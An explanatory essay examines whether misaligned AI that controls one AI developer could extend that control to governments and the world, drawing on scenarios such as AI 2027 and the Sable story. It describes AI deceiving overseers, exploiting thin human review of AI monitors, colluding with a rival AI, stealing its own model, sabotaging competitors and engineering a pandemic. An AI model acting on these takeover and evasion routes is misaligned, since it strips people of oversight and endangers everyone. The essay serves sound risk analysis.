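# Whether control of one AI developer could extend to control of the wider world

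## What it would mean to control an AI developer, and what would still be missing

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which humanity lastingly loses the power to decide its own future to AI systems. Researchers who take the possibility seriously worry mostly about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Many of their arguments start inside a single company. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes a scenario, ending in takeover, in which a fictional firm called Magma trains one model, Alex, and then runs many copies of it to automate research.

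In these stories, an AI first comes to direct the work of the company that built it, and then the company's reach turns into power over governments, armies and everyone else. Writers have given the second step less attention. An informal draft, *Preventing AI's from Taking Over the World*, describes this step as the probability that AI takes over the world given that it has taken over an AI lab, and calls the search for ways to lower that probability under-explored. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales similarly observes that most of the discussion tries to show that AI might seize vast power, and that few people ask whether humans would lose theirs as a result.

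### The developer and its in-house AI

A developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training is a very large calculation over text, code and other data that runs for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Staff then adjust the model's behaviour with further training, test it for faults and dangerous abilities, and sell access to it. Customers use it as a chatbot, build it into their own software or, increasingly, use it as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A developer can run many copies of one model at once, limited by its compute, meaning the chips and machine time it has.

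Developers also use their models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and some never to be released. They reason that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a company that automates their work pulls further ahead of its rivals and has little wish to show them how.

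An in-house model can differ a good deal from the product customers see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal system may also have permission to change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Outsiders see little of this, because internal systems don't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent testing that public products do. Regulators depend on what the company chooses or is obliged to tell them.

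Company disclosures suggest that AI developers already use their own models very heavily. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and by November its model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Each company reported its own numbers using its own measures, and the share of code a model writes does not show how much of the judgement it exercises. Anthropic classed Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still set the broad direction and make the go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model.

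### Inside a captured developer

A captured developer is one in which misaligned AI directs the work and the flow of information while the company's people still believe they are in charge. An ordinary day there would look much like one now. Agents write code and other agents review it. Overnight, agents run a batch of experiments, grade the results and draft a summary, which the head of a research team reads in the morning. She asks some questions, gets sensible answers from the same system and approves the next run. The decision is still hers, but misaligned AI has already influenced which experiments ran, which results she saw and how a worrying safety test came to look like a measurement error.

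People check little enough of what AI does to make this picture coherent. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or around 0.0001% or less of all the AI activity. That percentage somewhat overstates the problem, since a good filter could select the 50 most alarming cases for people to read. But the filter and the system that summarises the cases are both AI, so people in a captured developer would be relying on AI to report on AI.

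This kind of control depends on information and has no legal standing. The AI owns no shares, has no seat on the board and signs no contracts. Directors could still dismiss the chief executive, and an engineer could still revoke an agent's access to the company's machines. The AI would keep control only as long as nobody with such powers saw a reason to use them.

Two other dangers resemble this one. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes the first, in which the AI is obedient and the danger comes from the person using it to seize power. The second is an isolated incident. Apollo Research sorts loss of control into deviations, bounded cases and strict cases. Pistillo and colleagues explain a bounded case as one that does great damage but that people could contain, perhaps at great cost. They include a series of incidents in 2026 that began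 with internally deployed AI, in which agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Capture goes further than an incident because it covers the direction of the whole firm, but it still falls well short of takeover.

How capture might come about is a separate question from how far a captured developer could reach. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces the pathways to capture, assuming that a developer uses the AI for its own research and that the AI is highly capable, misaligned and disposed to hide its misalignment. Many people doubt that all of this will hold at once. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, but he still thinks it worth asking what would follow if it did. We can likewise assume capture and ask how far the developer's reach would extend.

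### What the company would still lack

If an AI captured a developer, it would have the use of a few thousand skilled employees, a famous product, a lot of money and a very large amount of machine reasoning, but the list of what it would still lack is longer.

- Armed force. A developer has no soldiers and no police. A state that decided to shut it down could send people through the door.
- Electricity. Data centres draw on grids that utilities run and governments regulate.
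- Chip factories. Developers depend on a handful of specialist manufacturers, most of them in other countries, for the hardware that wears out and goes out of date.
- Most of its data centres. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic spreads its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, and that capacity under contract is not the same as capacity with power, permits and a live connection. Google DeepMind is an exception, because its parent company owns data centres on a vast scale.
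- Courts and legislatures. Judges can freeze a company's accounts or enforce a contract against it, and lawmakers can change the terms on which it exists at all.

An AI that controlled its developer would have plenty of capacity to think but few of the usual means to act on its thinking. To extend its control, it would need a way to turn influence inside the developer into influence over people and institutions outside it. Possible routes are a lead in research, products in daily use, government contracts, the systems of cloud hosts (the companies that own the data centres), and money, including the lobbying it pays for. Apollo Research, in its summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warns that the capabilities concentrated in one company could eventually rival those of sovereign states. This forecast depends on an explosive acceleration of research inside the company, and it covers people at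 the company misusing the AI as well as the AI escaping the company's control.

Rivalling a state would still not be takeover. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that humans might suffer. Domination means that AI holds illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to find food and shelter, form social ties and build a decent life. Disenfranchisement leaves humanity as a whole without influence over how civilisation develops, and it comes closest to what most writers mean by takeover. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of loss would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

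The loss must also last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly limits loss of control to cases with "no clear path to regaining control". By this standard, a captured developer that caused a national blackout or swung an election would have done something terrible but would not have taken over, provided that people could still find out and put it right. Conversely, people could remain numerous and well fed after a takeover but have no say.

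### The argument in four steps

The case for fearing a captured developer is a chain, and all of it has to hold.

1. Misaligned AI captures a developer.
2. At least one outward route opens.
3. The influence gained that way becomes power over the people who hold physical force, such as armies, police and the officials who command them.
4. Nobody stops the process before the loss becomes lasting.

Physical force is a separate step because whoever commands it can cut a data centre's power, and money and market share can't prevent that. The AI might clear this step without commanding robots, if generals rely on its intelligence reports or a government can't function without its services. The final step depends mostly on time. An inspection regime that would uncover the problem within a year would be too late if the damage became irreversible in six months.

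Given capture of the developer, the chance of takeover is the chance that a route to wider power opens, times the chance that this leads to power over physical force, times the chance that nobody then intervenes in time. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Some writers think control of a leading developer would be enough to make the chance of takeover high, while others expect the company to stay dependent on outsiders who could contain it. Still others think people would hand over power without a struggle. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports the International AI Safety Report's matching distinction between active loss of control, in which AI opposes human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions until they can no longer supervise them. Bales uses "takeover" only for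 active seizure, but a lasting loss of control through delegation also counts here because the result for humanity could be the same.

### One route or four

Arguments for takeover often point out that the AI needs only one of several routes. How much comfort or alarm to take from that depends on a piece of arithmetic. Suppose there are four routes and each has a 20% chance of opening. The figure is an illustration, not an estimate. If the routes are independent, so that the failure of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The chance that at least one opens is therefore

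1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

If the four routes instead succeed or fail together, they are in effect one route, and the chance is 20%. The estimate for each route is the same in both calculations.

The truth probably lies somewhere between, because the routes share causes. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the AI is far more capable than the world's defences can cope with, in which case each route has an 80% chance of opening. Otherwise, each has a 5% chance. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one opens is now about 35%. If at least one does open, the probability that the AI is too capable for the world's defences rises from 20% to about 57%, so it is also less likely to be stopped later. Multiplying a modest chance for each step, as if the steps were independent, therefore gives too low an answer.

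Independence helps an AI that needs only one of four routes to work, because it gets four separate tries, but it hurts an AI that must get past four safeguards in turn. If each safeguard independently misses the AI 20% of the time, all four miss it 0.16% of the time, or about once in 600 attempts. If the safeguards share a weakness, so that whatever gets past one gets past all, the figure is 20% again. Much of the dispute about captured developers is therefore about which obstacles the AI could choose between, which it would have to clear in turn, and how much they have in common.

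Stix and colleagues recommend layers of protection on a "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer has holes and safety depends on the holes not lining up. Capture could line them up. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at the leading companies usually look at AI activity only after other AI has reviewed it. Outside the company, checks could come to depend on AI less visibly. A regulator, a cloud host and a newspaper that examine a developer with their own people and tools will tend to make different mistakes. If they all work from documents that the developer's AI drafted, or use the developer's model to check those documents, a single deception could get past all of them.

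## How published scenarios take AI from one company to the world

Several writers have used stories to fill in the steps after capture. This has an advantage over abstract argument, because a writer plotting a story with dates, committees and factories has to specify who outside the company agreed to what, who failed to notice, and who could no longer resist.

### A government that keeps agreeing

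*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these scenarios and has two endings. Its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The developer is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity and has significant control over its daily operations. The model is misaligned and plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

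People outside the company find out almost at once. OpenBrain's safety researchers collect evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and in October a whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times. Congress sends subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The White House, which also fears that the company has become too powerful, expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Some researchers warn the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that relying on it risks an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

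The misalignment is therefore detected in this story, and a committee with the power to stop the AI hears the case for doing so. In the other ending, the committee hears the same case, but two members vote differently and it decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, proves that Agent-4 has been lying, and shuts it down. Kokotajlo and his coauthors evidently think that outsiders could still rescue a company that misaligned AI already largely runs day to day.

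In the race ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain puts 400,000 copies of Agent-5 to work inside the company in November. The committee has already decided that things are probably fine, and it gives Agent-5 more freedom to run data centres, develop products, lobby the government and help with military research. China's leader, frightened by his experts' arguments that the AI is misaligned, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most of the American public favours talks, but the President sides with OpenBrain's leaders, who see no reason to stop while they are winning.

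In December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders start talking to Agent-5 directly. Most of them use it for hours a day, because it is better than any employee they have had and more engaging than any colleague. Officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. Within a few months Agent-5 knows everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the US government. It begins to slant its advice and broker favours between politicians, though nobody has given up any formal authority.

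Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at this point, but it prefers to wait because people could still "pull the plug". A note by Kokotajlo and colleagues adds that it cares more about reliability than speed, and that humans still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons. They still call December 2027 probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future, two and a half years before the killing starts and well before the robots exist. On their account, the outcome is settled once officials depend on the AI's advice, and command of physical force follows from that. This assumes a great deal about the power of advice, since it requires that Congress, the Cabinet and the armed forces all come under the influence of the same adviser, and that no large agency keep enough independent judgement to counter that influence.

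In the rest of the story, Agent-5 uses its influence to gain a larger role in the military. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. Many people lose their jobs but are happy to be replaced, because copies of Agent-5 in government manage the change so well. Only DeepCent's AI understands what is going on. It has misaligned goals of its own, so instead of raising the alarm, it agrees with Agent-5 that each will support the other's interests against humans. Each AI then warns its own country's generals about the weapons the other country is building. Despite their discomfort about taking people out of the loop, American commanders speed up the use of Agent-5 across the armed forces and the arms industry.

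Both governments open special economic zones, where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones. Workers who have lost their jobs move there for the pay, and Agent-5 directs them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. On its own, the robot economy would double in about a year, but it grows faster because it can buy from the human economy around it.

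In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop the arms build-up and replace both AIs with one successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to help both countries flourish. The two AIs proposed the deal and designed Consensus-1, which actually serves them. International monitors watch the chips being switched over and see nothing wrong. Governments around the world then allow more zones. By late 2029 people realise that they are obsolete and that the AIs could overpower them, but nothing bad seems to be happening. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

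AI Futures Project notes in its short summary of the scenario that getting the AI deployed more and more widely was not very difficult, because people wanted to do that anyway. The AI does not overpower anyone until the final months. Before then, it needs a committee, a president, generals, investors and many customers to make choices that seem sensible to them at the time.

### A chief executive behind the presidency

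The same group's October 2025 story about a power-hungry chief executive starts from a different danger, an AI that secretly obeys him. Its outward steps are still relevant because, as AI Futures Project points out, an AI that serves an ambitious executive would look basically identical from the outside to one that exploits him and later turns on him. Officials, competitors and voters would face the same events in either case.

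The executive moves against his American competitors in early 2028, when they are three to six months behind. OpenBrain's committee, influenced by Agent-5, lobbies for a single national AI project to keep the country ahead of China. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to effectively shut down the rival projects and give their compute to OpenBrain. Officially, the arrangement is closer to a partnership of equals. The heads of the other companies suspect the OpenBrain executive and demand that their own AIs audit his, which the government allows. The audits find nothing because the auditing systems are weaker than the one they are examining, and officials put the rivals' remaining doubts down to envy.

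This failure differs from the one we worried about in the previous section, where outside checks all came to rely on the developer's own AI. These auditors are independent and hostile, as one would want, but they are no use because they are outmatched. Independence would help only if their tools were nearly as capable as the system they examine.

Agent-5 then spreads through the economy and the government. The armed forces are reluctant to build it into their weapons, so they ask it to develop simpler, specialised AI instead. Agent-5 hides flaws in this AI that the Pentagon fails to detect. Meanwhile it writes the executive's speeches, undermines his rivals at key moments and tilts social media in his favour. A politician with close ties to him wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, until he makes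 the real decisions and the President's role is ceremonial. He doesn't need a coup, though he could probably use the flawed weapons to stage one.

For this to work, the President had to sign the order, the heads of the competing firms had to accept the merger, the Pentagon had to miss the flaws, and voters had to like what they saw. The scenario also lists other means to the same ends. For example, OpenBrain might outbid everyone for new chips instead of having its competitors merged, or the executive might become president mid-term through a vacant vice-presidency, as Gerald Ford did in 1974.

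The executive does not gain control of the whole world, because China keeps its own superintelligent AI and negotiates over how to divide Earth and space. The writers think that to go further he would have to neutralise the Chinese AI project and undermine nuclear deterrence. Control of the most powerful government on Earth would therefore not be enough to control the world, at least where another state has strong AI and nuclear weapons. The writers also assume that one company has a commanding lead. They think it would be harder for any one group to act against the government and civil society if several developers stayed close in capability.

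### Sable and the customers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The middle third is a story about an AI called Sable, summarised here from SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Sable, which belongs to a company called Galvanic, changes its own later behaviour without the engineers realising. Days afterwards, Galvanic releases it to corporate customers, who run copies on their own networks. The copies begin to cooperate, steal the model from Galvanic, and set up an unsupervised copy on about 2,000 chips to coordinate the others.

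Escape is the main difference from the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the AI stays in its data centre because it is gaining trust and power there anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues think escape is possible but not the most likely course, since people would eventually notice. They say it could still happen, for instance if an AI found it hard to make its successor share its goals.

After leaving Galvanic, Sable targets the company's next product, Sable-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of the model for the general public. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable breaks into the company and replaces Sable-mini with a version it designed itself. Galvanic releases that version, which gives Sable the use of a system that talks to people all over the world. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, featured the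 same step prominently in a 2024 thread about what an AI with access to a developer's servers could do. The AI spreads through the company's customers, who only have to keep using a product they already like.

Over the next two months Sable-mini earns money as a freelance remote worker, befriends isolated people, runs scams, influences lobbyists and supplies tools to criminals. It hires human helpers, one of whom keeps advanced robots in a remote barn. Three months later its main worry is competing AI. It sabotages other developers' training runs, stirs up scandals and introduces slight flaws into chip manufacturing. It can't reach some military laboratories because their computers aren't connected to outside networks.

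Sable extends its control through a pandemic. An engineered virus spreads from a San Francisco research institute and gives infected people several cancers at once. Sable-mini is the best available tool for designing treatments for individual patients, so the world devotes every suitable chip to running it. After six months a tenth of the human population is dead, and too few workers are left for anyone to object to automation. Factories build humanoid robots to fill the vacant jobs. About three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to redesign itself without changing its goals, becomes vastly more intelligent, and builds machines that operate without human help.

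No government has to approve anything before the pandemic, and afterwards governments and patients agree because the alternative is death. Sable's route therefore depends less on persuading officials than Agent-5's does, but much more on technical feats. Sable has to succeed at theft, fraud, sabotage and biological engineering while it is still weak enough to need human workers, and discovery at any point might lead the world to act against it. On the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they tried to depict an especially slow and comprehensible expansion from among the plausible ones, so they would expect a real one to be faster and harder to follow.

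The plot doesn't depend on every exotic feature of Sable. In its 40-minute video of the story, AI in Context replaced the single mind spread over 200,000 chips with many separate copies that reason in words, as current models do. AI in Context concludes that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. The change removes one objection to the story, but the theft, the sabotage and the virus would be just as hard.

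### How the forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* contains dates and quantities, so people can check it against events. In August 2026 AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. The group calculated that at 75%, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

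The group became more alarmed in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If METR is right, the speed-up due to AI has come five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. All the forecasters in the group now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

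Other data point towards a slower pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam looks at OpenAI figures on the length of the tasks that AI completes in real work inside the company. The length of tasks that AI gets right 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario projects. Both findings could be true, because AI might speed up a company's research by doing a huge number of short tasks while still failing at long ones too often to be trusted with them. Long tasks seem closer to what a captured developer's AI would need to do, since winning over a government or sabotaging a competitor takes months of sustained work.

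These measurements don't directly test the steps that take AI from one company to the wider world. They cover research, coding, revenue and compute, while the vote, the advice to the Cabinet and the robot factories all come in late 2027 or later. A forecast that is right about how fast AI improves could still be wrong about how governments behave.

One of the misses concerns the Chinese government. In the scenario, it begins merging Chinese AI companies' research in mid-2026 and gives the effort priority, but AI Futures Project acknowledges that this seems not to have happened. The group was about right that China would trail the United States by six months, since a later analysis found a gap of about seven. But the scenario then has China steal an American model in early 2027 and narrow the gap to within two months.

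That detail matters because the Chinese threat is the reason for almost every major decision, including keeping Agent-4, giving Agent-5 more autonomy, refusing the treaty, bringing AI into the armed forces and opening the zones. If the rival had been seven months behind, with no sign of a national effort, the worried researchers would have had a better chance of winning the vote. But officials have exaggerated foreign threats before, and an AI with access to the Cabinet would have good reason to encourage them to do so.

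The group's next project suggests how much depends on that rivalry. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, presents the new scenario as a wish list, not a prediction. Plan A starts from a similar timeline, but the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips jointly and to move existing chips into data centres that both sides inspect. The planners think they could trace 98.5% of the chips. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor each developer's AI, and human monitors investigate anything suspicious. AI-driven growth happens only in special economic zones that all parties monitor heavily. These measures close or monitor nearly every route that Agent-5 used, but the plan assumes that America makes only good decisions.

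### Coherence and likelihood

A story can give a coherent account of how a company's software could threaten an army, which helps readers who can't imagine that happening. It can't show that the events are likely. If a plot has ten steps after capture and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all ten happening is only about 11%, which may surprise readers who found every step convincing.

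In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, a co-writer of the scenario, recalls that the team put the chance of AIs developing the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. These goals, such as gaining resources, are useful for almost any purpose, and the AIs come to want them for their own sake. He says any specific guess about what an AI will want is unlikely to be right. For the chief-executive story, team members' guesses at the chance that an executive would become dictator through AI range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over first.

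The way the team wrote *AI 2027* may also have made its timeline too fast. They kept asking what would happen next, and started again many times until the result seemed plausible. In an online discussion headed *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of them says that the scenario was faster than their median forecast, though close to the year that most of them considered likeliest. Another participant replies that adding up the most likely next steps gives too early a date, because delays can be very long but no step can take less than zero time. For example, if five steps each most likely take two months but average four because some take much longer, the most likely times add up to ten months. But if the steps' durations follow a gamma distribution, a standard skewed curve, the most likely total is 18 months.

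Yudkowsky and Soares make a bolder claim for Sable. According to SuperSummary, they treat the methods, the timing and the company's precautions as illustrations, and only the ending as a prediction. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, where people can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. This is a fair reply to critics who find flaws in the virus or the barn, because a different plot could reach the same ending and the chances of all such plots add up.

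But the comparison assumes that greater skill can make up for starting with fewer resources, which is in dispute. Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent, whereas a captured developer starts with no soldiers, power stations or chip factories. A story in which skill makes up for that difference can't settle the dispute. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly objects that the book relies on vague theory and parables where readers would expect evidence. Mechanize wants AI to automate work, so it has a commercial interest in AI going ahead, but its complaint is fair when applied to Sable's steps beyond its developer.

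### Where each story puts the turning point

The three stories differ on when it becomes too late to stop a takeover. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the point of no return, in a sense, comes when the company carries on despite the warning signs. In the second story, the chief executive is in an essentially winning position by August 2027, before the government has set up any oversight. In both, the decisive event happens inside the company, and everything outside follows from it. Only Kokotajlo and his colleagues leave a real chance to stop the takeover after the AI has gained much of the control over the company, and that chance lasts a few months.

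The scenarios also differ on how long AI needs people, which affects how long a late discovery could still make a difference. Agent-5 directs human workers for at least a year while the robots multiply. Sable keeps the survivors of the pandemic it caused working even longer. The AI serving the executive never has to do without people, because he wants to rule over them.

| Scenario | First outward route | Human consent needed | When AI stops needing people |
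|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: race ending of *AI 2027* | Advice to Congress, the Cabinet and military leaders | A 6–4 committee vote, then the President, generals, investors and customers | By late 2029, after robot factories have spread around the world |
| AI Futures Project: the chief executive | Lobbying for a government order that merges rival projects | The President, rival companies' leaders, the Pentagon and voters | Never in the story; one man rules through the AI |
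| SuperSummary: Sable | Copies running on corporate customers' networks, then a public product | Customers at first; after the pandemic, governments and patients with little choice | About three years after it leaves the laboratory |

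## The case that control of a leading developer would be enough

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI no smarter than people could overpower everyone through sheer numbers.

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He sets aside why AI would attempt this. He supposes that people keep building systems with human-like research and planning abilities, and that these systems work together to overthrow humanity. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, based their arguments on AI far beyond human ability, which could invent decisive weapons or manipulate almost anyone. Karnofsky thinks that danger is real too, but that his argument holds without it.

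### Several hundred million workers

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, and the developer still has the chips when training ends, so it can use them to run a great many copies.

Karnofsky takes his figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra on how much compute human-level AI might need. He assumes that the first such model arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. He puts training at 10³⁰ FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetical operation, and running one copy at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

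10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years.

The compute that trained the model could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

He expects the number to grow from there. Some copies do paid work, and the money buys or rents more chips. Other copies look for ways to get more work out of each chip. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

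Karnofsky compares a large population of AIs without bodies to a planet of highly skilled people, about as numerous as us and multiplying fast, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the Internet. He argues that we would worry about those people, so we should worry about the AIs too. The comparison overstates the AIs' independence, since people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, while the AIs run on electricity that we supply. But it also understates the danger, because those people would be strangers, whereas AIs in a captured developer would already have colleagues, passwords and a good reputation.

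In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly imagines a country of 50 million people in a data centre, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten mental steps for each of ours. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He doesn't believe AI is bound to choose this, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

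### The headcount with today's figures

Nobody has built the model that Karnofsky describes, but we can do his division with a current one. The largest training run that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI, lists is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the cost of running a model, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs between 100 and 600 billion FLOP to produce a token, which is a word or a piece of one. Taking 300 billion, the compute that trained Grok 4 could produce

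5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.

Epoch AI offers two ways of converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses GPT-5's token use on software tasks that take a person an hour, which was between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. With 250 working days in a year, the compute would do the work of about 28 million people for a year by the first measure, and between 0.8 and 8 million by the second.

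Even the highest of these is less than a tenth of Karnofsky's figure. The Grok 4 training run was 2,000 times smaller than the one he assumed, while the computing power needed to run a worker's worth of AI is lower than his figure by a much smaller factor. The calculation also mixes two companies' models and probably gives too high a number, because Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5% to 30% of their top speed when serving users.

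But a developer has more chips than it uses for any one training run. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total compute at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, with 44% of it running models. It estimated that this share could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two measures of a worker's day, it calculated that this was equivalent to 7 million "digital workers", more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to 300 million, and the figure covers only tasks that AI can already do.

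The number of agents OpenAI could run has probably risen a lot since then. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's hardware capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times, while its raw compute grew 2.6 times. If OpenAI only kept pace with that growth in capacity, its 7 million agents would now be about 32 million.

Another calculation starts from the supply of chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range for the best models as 33 to 171 million agents at once. The world had over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so OpenAI's share was about 7%. The same share of the chips produced from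 2025 through 2027 would run roughly 2 to 12 million agents. If each agent worked 168 hours a week, against an employee's 40, their total hours would equal those of 10 to 50 million full-time staff.

Both calculations give tens of millions, well below Karnofsky's several hundred million but close to Amodei's 50 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is higher, projecting that by the end of 2027 the leading company will run 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on only 6% of its compute.

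A developer could run these numbers of agents, but it runs far fewer on its own work. Anthropic's 30,000 agents work about as many hours as 126,000 full-time staff. That count covers only the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), so other platforms would add to it, but much of a developer's compute serves customers or trains the next model. Misaligned AI that wanted millions of workers for its own purposes would have to take compute from customers, who would notice slower service, or from training runs that staff are waiting for, or else hide its work inside jobs that people had asked for.

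Money would not remove this limit quickly. Li and Bye base their forecast on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits AI chip production, so more money would mostly get a developer a larger share of a limited supply. The developer is already buying as fast as it can. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026). Li and Bye also warn that there could be a glut if demand for agents doesn't keep up. A glut would reduce what each copy could earn but make chips cheaper to rent for other purposes.

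### What a headcount leaves out

Thirty million copies of one model are not equivalent to thirty million people. In a report listed in *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that progress could stall even with millions of virtual researchers, because somebody has to divide the work, coordinate it and put the results back together. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If n reviewers each make errors of the same size, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of r, then averaging their judgements is only as good as averaging those of

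n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two.

How much this matters depends on the task. Searching software for security holes is easy to divide among copies, since each can examine a different program, and so is much of the paid work in Karnofsky's argument. But a takeover would also depend on a few large judgements, such as how a government would react to a discovery, and a million copies might all make the same mistake about these. In laboratory work, Amodei notes, AI may have to wait for the physical world to respond, however fast it thinks.

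Copies of an AI with the same goal would also have less reason to betray one another than human conspirators, who leak their plans because they fall out, lose their nerve or want a reward. But a trick that got one copy to reveal its purpose would probably work on the rest.

AI copies are also much easier to stop than people. Epoch AI lists a data center in New Carlisle, run by Amazon for Anthropic, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Cutting the electricity there would stop as much work as sending home the workforce of a sizeable country.

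### A headquarters safe from shutdown

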